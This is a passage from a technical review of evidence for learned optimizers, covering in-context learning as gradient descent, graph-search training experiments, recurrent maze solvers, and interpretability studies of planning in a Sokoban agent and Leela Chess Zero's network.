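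Nostalgebraist distinguished a program that can take the derivative of any function from one that computes a particular formula that happens to be a derivative. The attention layer is the second kind. Its values are proportional to $y_i - w_0x_i$, which is correct for squared error, whereas a layer that minimised absolute error would need only the sign of that difference. The layer doesn't represent squared error as a setting that could be changed, so it arguably fails Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that an optimizer represent its objective explicitly. Nostalgebraist argues that without this requirement, we could call any program an optimizer by inventing an objective that its behaviour maximises.

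The post describes the requirement as reasonable but hard to apply. Suppose a network could switch between minimising three kinds of error depending on the prompt, or changing one internal parameter made it minimise something else. It isn't clear how much of the circuit could change before it counted as a different circuit rather than the same optimizer with a new target.

The claim that a network has an inner model is less open to the objection that it is vacuous than the claim that it has an inner loss. If a network uses several layers to improve an estimate of $W$, an experimenter can look for the intermediate estimates, and each should fit the context better than the last. An arbitrary program with an invented objective need not contain any such sequence.

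### Pretrained language models

Language models learn from examples in a prompt without separate training for it, so they were an obvious place to look for the same mechanism. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* lists what an explanation would have to specify: the inner model, the activations that store it, the loss it minimises, how the network gets that loss from a prompt in ordinary language, and which prompts trigger the process. In the regression experiments, the researchers knew the family of tasks and could derive most of these answers in advance.

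In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B's learning from examples in a prompt with gradient descent on the same examples. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently, and they differed in how much the order of the examples mattered. Shen and colleagues also objected that earlier experiments had trained networks specifically to learn from context, and that the hand-built weights were unlike those of real language models.

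Similarity scores can also be high when a model isn't running gradient descent. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) reports that untrained models, which can't learn from a prompt, got scores comparable to those that others had taken as evidence of gradient descent. It also points out that gradient descent adjusts early layers using error signals from later ones, but when a model reads a prompt, its early layers can't use anything that later layers compute for the same token.

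These findings are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as training the whole language model on its examples. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal, in which the network fits a small inner model without changing its own weights. The 2023 experiments also partly answer the objection about special training, because those networks were trained only to predict the next item. But their data were lists of continuous numbers, which von Oswald and colleagues describe as far from language.

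*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the gradient-descent account from regression to classification and from linear to softmax attention. In this version, the network adjusts a function built from similarities between inputs, rather than a linear model. This is closer to what language models do, but it is not yet known whether their in-context learning works this way.

### Layers with a built-in optimizer

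Other researchers have stopped waiting for training to produce the optimizer and have put it in the architecture. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a "mesa-layer", which replaces the sum in linear attention with the exact solution of a regression problem:

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\|v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'}\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2.$$

Here the keys $k$ are the inputs to the inner model, the values $v$ are its targets, and $\lambda$ controls the penalty on large entries. A network with one softmax attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed a standard transformer with seven attention layers on all three families of sequences in the study. Deeper standard transformers came closer to the two-layer network's performance, as we would expect if their layers were gradually computing the same solution.

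The original mesa-layer had to process a sequence one item at a time, which made training slow. MesaNet, a 2025 architecture, solves the same kind of problem but can process many positions in parallel. Its developers tested it on language models with about a billion parameters. It uses a standard iterative solver, so it uses more computation for each answer than similar recurrent designs.

These networks certainly optimize while they run, but they aren't learned optimizers, because people wrote the procedure and its loss into the design. Training determines only what the layer fits, through the keys and values. Their success shows that this kind of optimization is useful for predicting text, which makes it more plausible that ordinary transformers would learn to approximate it.

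### Fitting a model and choosing an action

A transformer that improves an inner model over several layers meets a broad definition of a learned optimizer, because it refines a candidate according to a criterion. A single gradient step is a marginal case, since the layer makes one fixed correction without checking whether it helps. In both cases, the candidates are descriptions of the data in the context, and the criterion is how well they fit. The network doesn't propose actions, predict their outcomes, or rank those outcomes. A maze-solver like those in the earlier examples has to compare routes, so it is a different sort of optimizer even if it also refines its answer layer by layer.

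One commenter on the forum post agreed that these networks don't pursue consequences, but argued that the result still removes an objection to learned optimization. The objection was that an internal optimization algorithm might be too inefficient, or too unnatural for a network, to emerge from training. In the regression experiments, ordinary gradient descent produced one in networks with only a few layers. An attention layer compares each token with the earlier ones whatever its weights are, so using those comparisons for a gradient step takes no extra computation. Vendrov's objection that a search wastes computation doesn't apply here, since fitting the inner model is close to the best way for the network to use its layers.

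Regression is an unusually easy case for learning an optimization procedure, though. The gradient has a simple formula, all the examples contribute to it in parallel, and every additional step improves the prediction, so training can find a short procedure first and then lengthen it. Planning a route involves discrete choices whose combinations multiply with each step, and it also requires a model of what each choice leads to. The experiments are therefore good evidence that gradient descent can learn an internal optimization procedure when the procedure takes little computation and is useful from the first step, but only weak evidence that it will learn to search over actions.

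## Experiments that train networks on search problems

A partly learned route search, unlike a partly learned regression procedure, may give gradient descent no signal about how to improve it. Several groups have therefore trained networks to find paths, using architectures that can express a suitable search procedure, and tested whether the networks learn it.

### Graphs with and without easy cues

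In *Transformers struggle to learn to search*, a transformer receives a start point, a goal point and a list of one-way links between points, with no loops. It must output the next point on a path to the goal in a single forward pass. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, the number of steps the network must search from the start to identify the right next point.

The researchers trained the same six-layer design on three kinds of graph. In random graphs, the lookahead was usually one or two, and larger values were exponentially rarer. The network trained on them had low accuracy at a lookahead of five, although its training data included such cases. The second kind was star-shaped, with separate chains leading out from the start, and the network trained on it had mixed results on the other two kinds. The third kind included every lookahead equally often, and they designed its graphs so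 that simple heuristics would fail. The network trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

To find the network's method, the researchers altered attention weights one at a time, noted which changes affected the answer, and swapped points in the input to see what information each important weight carried. They found that in almost all examples the network merged paths much as in Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling method, with each layer joining two sets of reachable points into one up to twice as large. The network must also choose a next point that leads to the goal, so it is closer to search in the narrow sense than a network that only reports whether two points are connected.

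The learned method was less general than it could have been. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. The network had more layers than its training problems needed, so it could merge sets smaller than the largest available without losing training accuracy.

With the network's size fixed, the share of random initializations from which training succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to get past it. At intermediate graph sizes, training succeeded from some initializations and failed from others with the same architecture and data, so the network could represent a solution at those sizes, but training didn't always find it.

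The researchers had only partial success when they trained networks to continue a written depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, but learning was still harder on larger graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn this procedure by an idealised form of gradient descent and apply it to new graphs. The proof requires carefully curated search traces, so it shows that the procedure can be learned under favourable conditions, but not that ordinary training will find it quickly.

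### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a six-layer transformer that finds paths in trees of 16 points. It trained on 150,000 trees and got 99.7% of the paths right on new ones. To choose each move from the root towards the goal, it works backwards:

1. The first layer brings the two ends of each link together in one token, and copies the goal to the last position in the sequence.
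2. The next layer finds the link that leads into the goal and copies that link's starting point to the last position.
3. Each later layer does the same for the point it has just found, moving one level up the tree.

Six layers can therefore climb five links. The researchers tested this by replacing each layer's attention output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the same point lay at the relevant height above the goal. The network performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five links, as expected if each layer passes on only that point.

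For longer paths, the network uses spare tokens, such as commas, as working memory. While it traces a path up the tree from the goal at the last position, it traces fragments from other points in the tree at these tokens, and later layers join the fragments that overlap. Brinkmann and colleagues found that overwriting the stored fragments had little or no effect on paths of up to five links but a large effect on longer ones.

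The last two layers also apply a heuristic, favouring children of the current point that have children of their own. This rules out some dead ends, because a child with no children cannot lead to a distant goal. The network therefore combines an exact procedure for nearby goals with informed guesses for distant ones, as limited depth should encourage. Either part of such a mixture could decide the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes a chess network whose later layers sometimes override a correct move found by looking ahead.

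Each node in a tree has only one parent, so moving up the tree involves no choice and is not search in the narrow sense. Preparing fragments in the spare tokens is closer to search, because the network prepares several before it has identified which one is required. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) extends the analysis to one-layer transformers that write out their steps. To get from root to goal, these transformers first write the path from goal to root and then reverse it.

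### When the training objective gives the answer away

Suppose a graph has two arms, 7→3→9→5 and 7→8→2→6, and a network must write the path from 7 to 5, which is 7, 3, 9, 5. Language models normally train by predicting each token from the correct tokens before it. When the network predicts the 9, it already has the 3 and only has to look up the link that starts there. Only the first move, from 7 to 3 or 8, is hard to predict.

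Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained transformers and a recurrent architecture called Mamba on 200,000 such "path-star" graphs. The networks fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, with $d$ arms, they found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first move along an arm, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, wherever the goal was.

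This shortcut also removes almost all of the learning signal from the later tokens. Those tokens could have taught the network to trace the path back from the goal, one link at a time. Once the shortcut predicts them, the network has to learn the whole backward procedure from the first move alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan model this as choosing the right operation at each of $l$ steps from $|C|$ candidates. If one wrong operation spoils the answer, there are $|C|^l$ combinations, and getting most of the operations right does not lower the loss. With ten candidates and four steps, only one combination in 10,000 lowers the loss, so even a short procedure can be almost impossible for gradient descent to find.

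Two changes to training support this explanation. Asking for the path in reverse order, from goal to start, made the task much easier because each point has only one link leading into it. Replacing the revealed part of the answer with dummy tokens forced the network to work out every point from the graph alone. This second change succeeded on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks could not fit even the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also reports that its results were inconsistent.

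A less drastic change is to train the network to predict several future tokens at once. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer extra outputs for later tokens during training, then used only the ordinary next-token output to generate answers. On graphs with two arms of five points, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, given 500,000 training examples.

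A further experiment used trees that branch at every step, so the previous point no longer determines the next one. Ordinary training began to work, which confirms that the shortcut had been a large part of the problem. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with little data or small networks. In a simplified two-layer network, this advantage came from the extra output, which trains the first layer to find the goal even before the second layer works. The second layer can then learn to find the point before the goal.

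Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that multi-token prediction did not reliably solve path-star graphs with a fixed set of 200,000 examples and larger graphs. Their method, which trains a network to predict its next internal state as well as the next token, kept accuracy close to 100% on all three graph shapes they tested, including one with seven arms of seven points. Success therefore depends on the amount of data and the size of the graph as well as on removing the shortcut.

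The path-star task tests whether a network can learn to look ahead before it answers. It provides weaker evidence about narrow search, because following the only path back from the goal involves no comparison. Boolean satisfiability, which asks for true-or-false values that meet a list of constraints, has no such easy backward route. Huang, Zhou and colleagues raised accuracy on this task from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven-token prediction. This result suggests search more strongly, but they did not trace the method their networks used.

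### Counting instead of updating a state

A network can also learn a procedure quite different from the obvious step-by-step one. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied finite automata, which have a fixed set of states and update their state after each input:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after input $\sigma_t$, and $\delta$ is the update rule. In a simple example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

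| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, changing at every 1 | odd | odd | even | odd |
| Number of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row needs one update after another, so 100 inputs take 100 serial steps. The last two rows need only a sum, which attention can compute for every position in parallel, and then a conversion from sums to remainders. Liu and colleagues call any solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input, so a shortcut can be exactly correct.

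Researchers trained transformers with one to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same kind. Individual runs were unstable, and some lost accuracy as training continued.

On parity, the trained networks failed when 1s became much more or less common than in training. This fits the counting method. If 0s and 1s are equally likely, fewer than one sequence in a billion has 80 or more 1s out of 100, so a network trained on up to a million sequences will almost certainly never see such a total or be trained to give the correct remainder for it. A recurrent network that updates its state at each step doesn't need to learn a remainder for each total, and the one Liu and colleagues tested remained perfectly accurate.

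Transformers gained the same robustness when trained to write down each state before computing the next, with attention biased towards recent tokens. The path-merging method in graph search is also a shortcut in Liu and colleagues' sense, since it covers many links with few layers. Parallel methods like these are real algorithms, but a network may learn them only for the range of counts or distances in its training data.

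### Running a maze solver for longer

A network that reuses the same layers can take more steps on a harder problem. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced a task suited to testing this. The network receives an image of a maze and has to mark the best route, and its answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) reports that recurrent networks trained on small mazes with 20 repetitions solved about half of the large ones, and more when run for longer. They also did better on large mazes than networks with the same number of separate layers. This is close to the proposed comparison between 60 different layers and one layer run 60 times, and it supports the idea that reusing weights makes a general procedure easier to learn. But the study measured success on larger mazes, which does not show whether either network searched.

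Early designs could lose a correct answer if they ran for too long, a problem called overthinking. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) reduces this problem by feeding the original maze back into the network at every repetition. A network trained on 9×9 mazes with 30 repetitions could solve an extremely large maze when run for 10,000 repetitions. Adding random noise to its activations after the first repetition slowed it only slightly, but the same noise ruined the performance of networks without the repeated input.

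This is strong evidence of a repeatable procedure, but the procedure could still be a simple local rule, such as filling in every dead end until only the route remains. That rule doesn't compare routes, and it fails in mazes with loops, where a wrong turn may not lead to a dead end. Varying maze size alone cannot distinguish dead-end filling from a flood-fill search, so *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) separates size from two other kinds of difficulty: extra openings, which create loops, and whether the start is in a dead end.

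Looped transformers have a limit that depends on how they were trained. In Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, a simplified network that learned graph connectivity with three loops could solve paths four times as long with six. It failed with fewer loops or more. Each loop triples the distance covered, but training also teaches the network to hedge against paths that three loops cannot finish, by adding the same small amount to every pair of points. After $t$ loops, the part of the output that depends on the graph has the weight

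$$\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2},$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If this weight were 90% after three loops, it would be 72% after four, 38% after five, 5% after six and about 0.01% after seven. Eventually the uniform part dominates and the network reports connections that do not exist. Training with more loops leaves fewer unfinished paths and brings $\gamma$ closer to 1, so the useful range widens.

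### Starting with easy problems

A curriculum, which moves from easy to hard problems, lets training reward partial search. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained pretrained language models to choose the next step of a proof without writing intermediate steps. They raised the maximum lookahead only when the model got 98% of recent examples right. When they raised it by eight at a time, a model with 600 million parameters reached 98% accuracy on lookaheads up to 256. The same model reached about 45% when trained on the full range from the start with the same amount of computation.

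The lookahead had to be increased in small steps. Training stalled at a lookahead of 192 with steps of 32, and at 128 with steps of 64. We would expect this if each stage has to extend a procedure learned in the previous stage.

With the curriculum, larger models reached longer lookaheads than smaller ones from the same family with the same pretraining data, whereas the earlier graph experiments had found no clear benefit from size. Progress slowed for every model, and the fitted curves level off at lookaheads of about 51, 82 and 235 for models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The estimate of 235 is the least certain because the largest model had reached only 133 when training ended.

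These problems were deep but narrow. The hardest ones had two chains of equal length, one of which led to the goal. With the same computation, the lookahead reached fell from 128 with two chains to 72 with three and 64 with four. The researchers did not examine how the models solved the problems either, and a model could solve the two-chain problems by working back from the goal.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that cannot work backwards because it has to explore a tree it cannot see in advance. After training on trees of depth one, the agent's success falls exponentially as trees get deeper. Further training on trees of depth two produces a depth-first search that works on deeper trees. Depth two may be enough because it is the first depth at which the agent has to exhaust a branch before backing out of it.

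### From synthetic graphs to natural data

In these experiments, networks learned to search when learning part of the procedure already improved their score. Short lookaheads, reversed answers and predictions of later tokens all reward partial learning in this way. Networks learned shortcuts when an easier cue predicted most of the training answers or when, as Ye and colleagues found for connectivity, too many examples needed a deeper network. More training examples from the same distribution do not fix either problem.

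Natural data probably resembles the random graphs more than the balanced ones. Huang, Nickell and colleagues note that problems with a very long lookahead are rare in real reasoning data, which is why they generated their own. A network trained on ordinary text also receives each earlier word of an answer as input, so it can learn the path-star shortcut wherever a later word has to be planned before an earlier one. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that some stories have this structure, since an author may have to plan the backstory before writing the conflict that comes first, but they did not test this directly.

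Natural data may also be more favourable than the synthetic tasks suggest, because it mixes easy and hard problems and often includes written reasoning. In the curriculum experiments, the 600-million-parameter model pretrained on natural data reached a lookahead of 35 with about 117 times less computation than the same architecture starting from random weights. A pretrained model may therefore be able to learn tasks that small networks trained from scratch fail to learn.

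Attempts to reproduce the synthetic results in language models have had smaller effects. When Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on web text, predicting internal states raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks only from 58.8% to 59.2%. Many of those benchmarks test knowledge or common sense and may need little planning. Compared with training on the full range from the start, the lookahead curriculum improved results on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks and raised the score on one test of multi-step deduction by 14.3 percentage points. Each result came from a single training run, and better heuristics for deduction could explain a higher score as well as deeper search could.

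## Planning inside game-playing networks

Games are more complex than synthetic graphs, but their rules are exact, so researchers can compare a network's activations with its later moves square by square. Most of this work has examined either the recurrent Sokoban player that Guez's team designed in 2019 or the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Both networks can choose moves without a search program, though Leela normally uses one.

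### A Sokoban player trained on rewards

Guez and colleagues stacked three convolutional layers with memory and ran the stack three times before each move, which gives nine layers of computation. The same weights apply at every square and on every run. The layers keep their memory from one move to the next, so a plan can develop over many moves. They trained the network using only rewards, mainly for getting boxes onto targets and finishing the level, with a small penalty for each step.

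After a billion steps of training, the recurrent network solved 99% of new levels. An ordinary convolutional network with about as many weights solved 92%, and a feedforward ResNet with about 25 times as many solved 96%. The gap was much wider after 20 million steps, when the recurrent network solved 80% of levels, the convolutional network 25% and the ResNet 14%. Three designs with planning steps built into the architecture ended at between 56% and 84%, so the advantage here came from reusable computation rather than a ready-made planning structure.

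Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the full network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For a smaller network with one layer, run once per move, the difference was 33.5 points. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on their training levels. The researchers think a large set works as a natural curriculum, where success on some levels prepares the network for harder ones. If so, variety makes a general method easier to learn, as well as making memorisation less useful. The 2019 formula leaves out the first of these effects.

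*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also reports that extra time helps. Six extra steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, though it dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The network also takes extra time without being forced to. It sometimes walks in a circle before making a move it can't undo, and its plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times. Each step reduces the reward, so the benefit of the additional computation seems to have outweighed this penalty during training.

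### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes that each read the 32 numbers a layer stores for one square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Across the whole board, the predictions joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Probes given only the board did far worse, so the network must have computed most of this information. The predictions also became more accurate over 15 extra runs of the stack.

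Editing the agent's planned route nearly always changed its path, but editing a box's planned route was less reliable. In levels where a box could take a short or a long route, edits to the last layer made the agent choose the long one 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits. For first-layer edits, the figures were 56.2% and 31.5%.

Those levels were fairly simple and built by hand. On hard levels, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that editing one planned push produced the intended push 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Edits tended to fail when the new push would leave a box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. The stored plan therefore guides the agent's moves,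 but other parts of the network keep correcting the plan.

Bush and colleagues also tested saved copies of the network from the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans were easier to decode gained more from extra thinking time. This links the plans to the behaviour that first suggested planning, although both could simply improve with training.

### How the network builds a route

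*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) recovered much of the planning procedure from the network's weights. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each of which stores one number for every square. The researchers identified 59 of these as path channels. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will be pushed to the right.

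Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 5, so the agent has to push it right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the procedure works as follows:

1. Weights that read the board raise the "push right" value at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target.
2. One set of recurrent weights extends the route forward from the box to square 2. Another extends it backward from the target to square 3, and the two pieces meet.
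3. To turn a corner, weaker weights pass the activation from one direction's channel to another's. A route therefore tends to go straight on until something blocks it.
4. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop the route from running past them.
5. If a route hits a wall, the extension weights carry the negative values back along it and erase its last few steps.
6. If two directions are still active on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

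The network has separate channels for pushes that are due soon and pushes more than about ten moves away. It can therefore plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later.

The fifth step is a form of backtracking. In one 20×20 level, the route growing backward from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned, and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back to the junction and weakened the choice of that branch. The other branch replaced it and connected with the route from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this edit on many cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned step had faded next to a negative value. The edit stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative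 values also have other uses.

To test how much the network relies on the path channels, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute the channel's values from the current board.

| Channels erased | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |

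The last row compares equal numbers of channels, because erasing 59 would probably do more damage than erasing 37 whatever they contained. Erasing path channels still did about four times as much harm. But the other channels also mattered, and the researchers could not interpret 21 of them.

They also used their account to repair a failure. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, and on a 40×40 board its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the team scaled up the recurrent weights, the routes lasted longer and the network solved the level. The main text gives the multiplier as 1.4, but the detailed results report success at 1.2 and a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. Either way, the learned procedure could work on larger boards, but training had made the weights only strong enough for small ones.

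Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar path channels and extension weights, and most showed the same competition between directions. In the main network, the weight pattern behind this competition appeared after about 19 million of the two billion training steps. It may have appeared this early because a network that can extend a route by only two or three squares can still earn reward by pushing some nearby boxes onto targets.

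The account doesn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives every legal move a probability. The full engine uses these probabilities to guide a tree search toward the most promising continuations. Without the search, the network still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, using a single forward pass per position.

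Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether that pass takes future moves into account. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. They used three methods to look for signs of that third move while the network was choosing the first.

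**Replacing activations.** The researchers changed a detail of each position so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its activations for one square into the run on the original. In layer 10, doing this for the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

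One attention head in a late layer often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Deleting this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Another 78 heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Blocking information from the third move's landing square through the heads that match the piece landing there lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. This suggests that the network uses these heads to work out what the piece could do from its new square.

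A simple probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained network.

These results make it very likely that Leela's network uses information about future moves in difficult tactical positions. They provide little evidence about ordinary positions, where heuristics may be enough. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

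Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used a probe to find traces of the player's own moves up to the seventh, though for the seventh the probe was only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The attention head that links the third move to the first also links the fifth, and it responds to the pattern of landing squares rather than to how far ahead the moves are. So the network seems to apply one mechanism at several distances, even though it has no loop.

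Cruz then chose 609 positions in which the network favoured two good moves. Disturbing the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This would happen if the network compared the two lines, but it could also happen if two separate pattern detectors each supported their own move, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1 and weakening one move therefore raises the others. The opponent's replies had no significant direct effect, even though probes could partly decode them. This is odd if the network is searching, since a chess search has to take those replies into account. Cruz concludes that he can't tell whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

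### Correct moves that the last layers reject

Even if a network looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. Sandmann and colleagues passed the activations from each layer of Leela's network through its output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same difficulty filter. In every forgotten puzzle, the network gave the right follow-up moves a probability above 50% once the right first move was played for it.

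Jenner and colleagues' three tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The probe, for instance, reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved ones. The researchers also selected the forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the right move still ranked first in the next-to-last layer. When they deleted the link from the third move to the first, the right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest it stayed first, so it must have had other support, possibly including heuristics.

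In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the rejected solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Early and middle layers give more weight to threats against the opponent, while late layers give more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the errors, Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random edits helped much less.

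In the general set, the edited network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, for which a middle layer had already found the answer, and 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves, so part of the gain probably comes from making the network play more boldly in general. Still, the rate was almost twice as high on the forgotten puzzles, which supports the explanation that a learned preference for safe play overrides the middle layer's answer.

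This preference against sacrifices is probably useful in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad. A network can therefore learn both look-ahead and a heuristic that contradicts it. The positions that come up most often in training will determine their relative strength, so finding a planning mechanism is not enough to predict the network's behaviour.

### Training a network to imitate a search

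Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that building search into a system should reduce the need for learned search. Leela looks like a counterexample, because its network learned to look ahead even though the engine already has a tree search. The training signal may explain this, since the network is trained to match the share of visits that the tree search gives to each move. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches by an earlier model.

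Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 20%. The tree search explores the move, finds a forced checkmate, and ends with 90% of its visits on the sacrifice. The loss compares this result with the probability the network gave before the search, so training pushes the network to give the sacrifice 90% on its own. One way the network can do that is by looking ahead internally.

The 2019 claim applies instead when training rewards the final move of the whole system. If the attached search finds the checkmate anyway, the network gains little by finding it too. A built-in search therefore reduces the need for a learned one only if the network isn't trained to reproduce the search's results. Training the network to imitate the search may even increase that need, because a stronger search produces targets that depend more on what happens later in the game.

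Leela alone can't show that imitating search caused the look-ahead. The Sokoban network learned to plan with no search to imitate, and a chess network trained only on the results of its games might also learn to look ahead. A fair test would be to train the same transformer once to imitate search and once only on game results, to the same playing strength, and repeat Jenner and colleagues' measurements on both.

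The network also hasn't learned to copy the search completely. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training target was right and the network failed to match it. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the next-to-last layer was closer to the target than the final output was. Such positions probably never came up in training, so nothing had corrected the network's tendency to play safe there.

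### What the two networks have in common

| | Sokoban network | Leela's network |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Three runs per move, with memory between moves | None; one pass per position |
| Weight sharing | Across squares and across runs | Across squares, but each layer has its own weights |
| Training instances | 900,000 generated levels | Positions from a very large number of games |
| Training signal | Rewards for progress and for finishing | Move preferences from a tree search |
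| Distance ahead | Up to about 50 steps for boxes | Up to seven moves, with weak evidence at the seventh |

Leela is not recurrent, so some form of look-ahead is clearly possible without recurrence. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a feedforward ResNet that plays Sokoban, as does *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. But as the description-length argument would predict, the clearest case of a general, repeatable procedure comes from the network that reuses its weights over time.

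The distances in the last row are not directly comparable. Nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it, and 50 steps may include a lot of walking along an obvious path. In chess, an opponent can answer every move, so seven moves may involve far more possibilities. The two networks also differ in too many ways for us to attribute the contrast to recurrence alone.

Sharing weights across squares may matter in both Sokoban and chess, since a network then has to learn only once what a push or a knight move does. Both games also have far more positions than a network could usefully store. That agrees with the prediction that variety favours computation at run time, but the studies of internal planning in Sokoban all used networks trained on the full set of levels. Nobody has yet shown that the path channels disappear in a network trained on 1,000 levels, which would test the prediction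 more directly.

The training signals have less in common, since one network learned from its own successes and the other from a search program's choices. Look-ahead apparently doesn't depend on either kind of signal. But both give credit for partial progress. Placing a single box on its target earns a reward, and predicting the search program's choices slightly better lowers the loss.

### Whether building a route counts as search

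Taufeeque and colleagues say that their Sokoban network settles whether learned optimizers that act in an environment exist. Their earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had concluded with low confidence that the same network does not search in the narrow sense. They had found a plan in the network, but no competing plans held at the same time and no stored value for each plan.

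The later study supplies part of what was missing. In a level with two equally good routes, both are active at first, and then one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. The extension weights also contain part of a transition model, which describes how each action changes the board. They encode where a pushed box will go and mark moves into walls as impossible.

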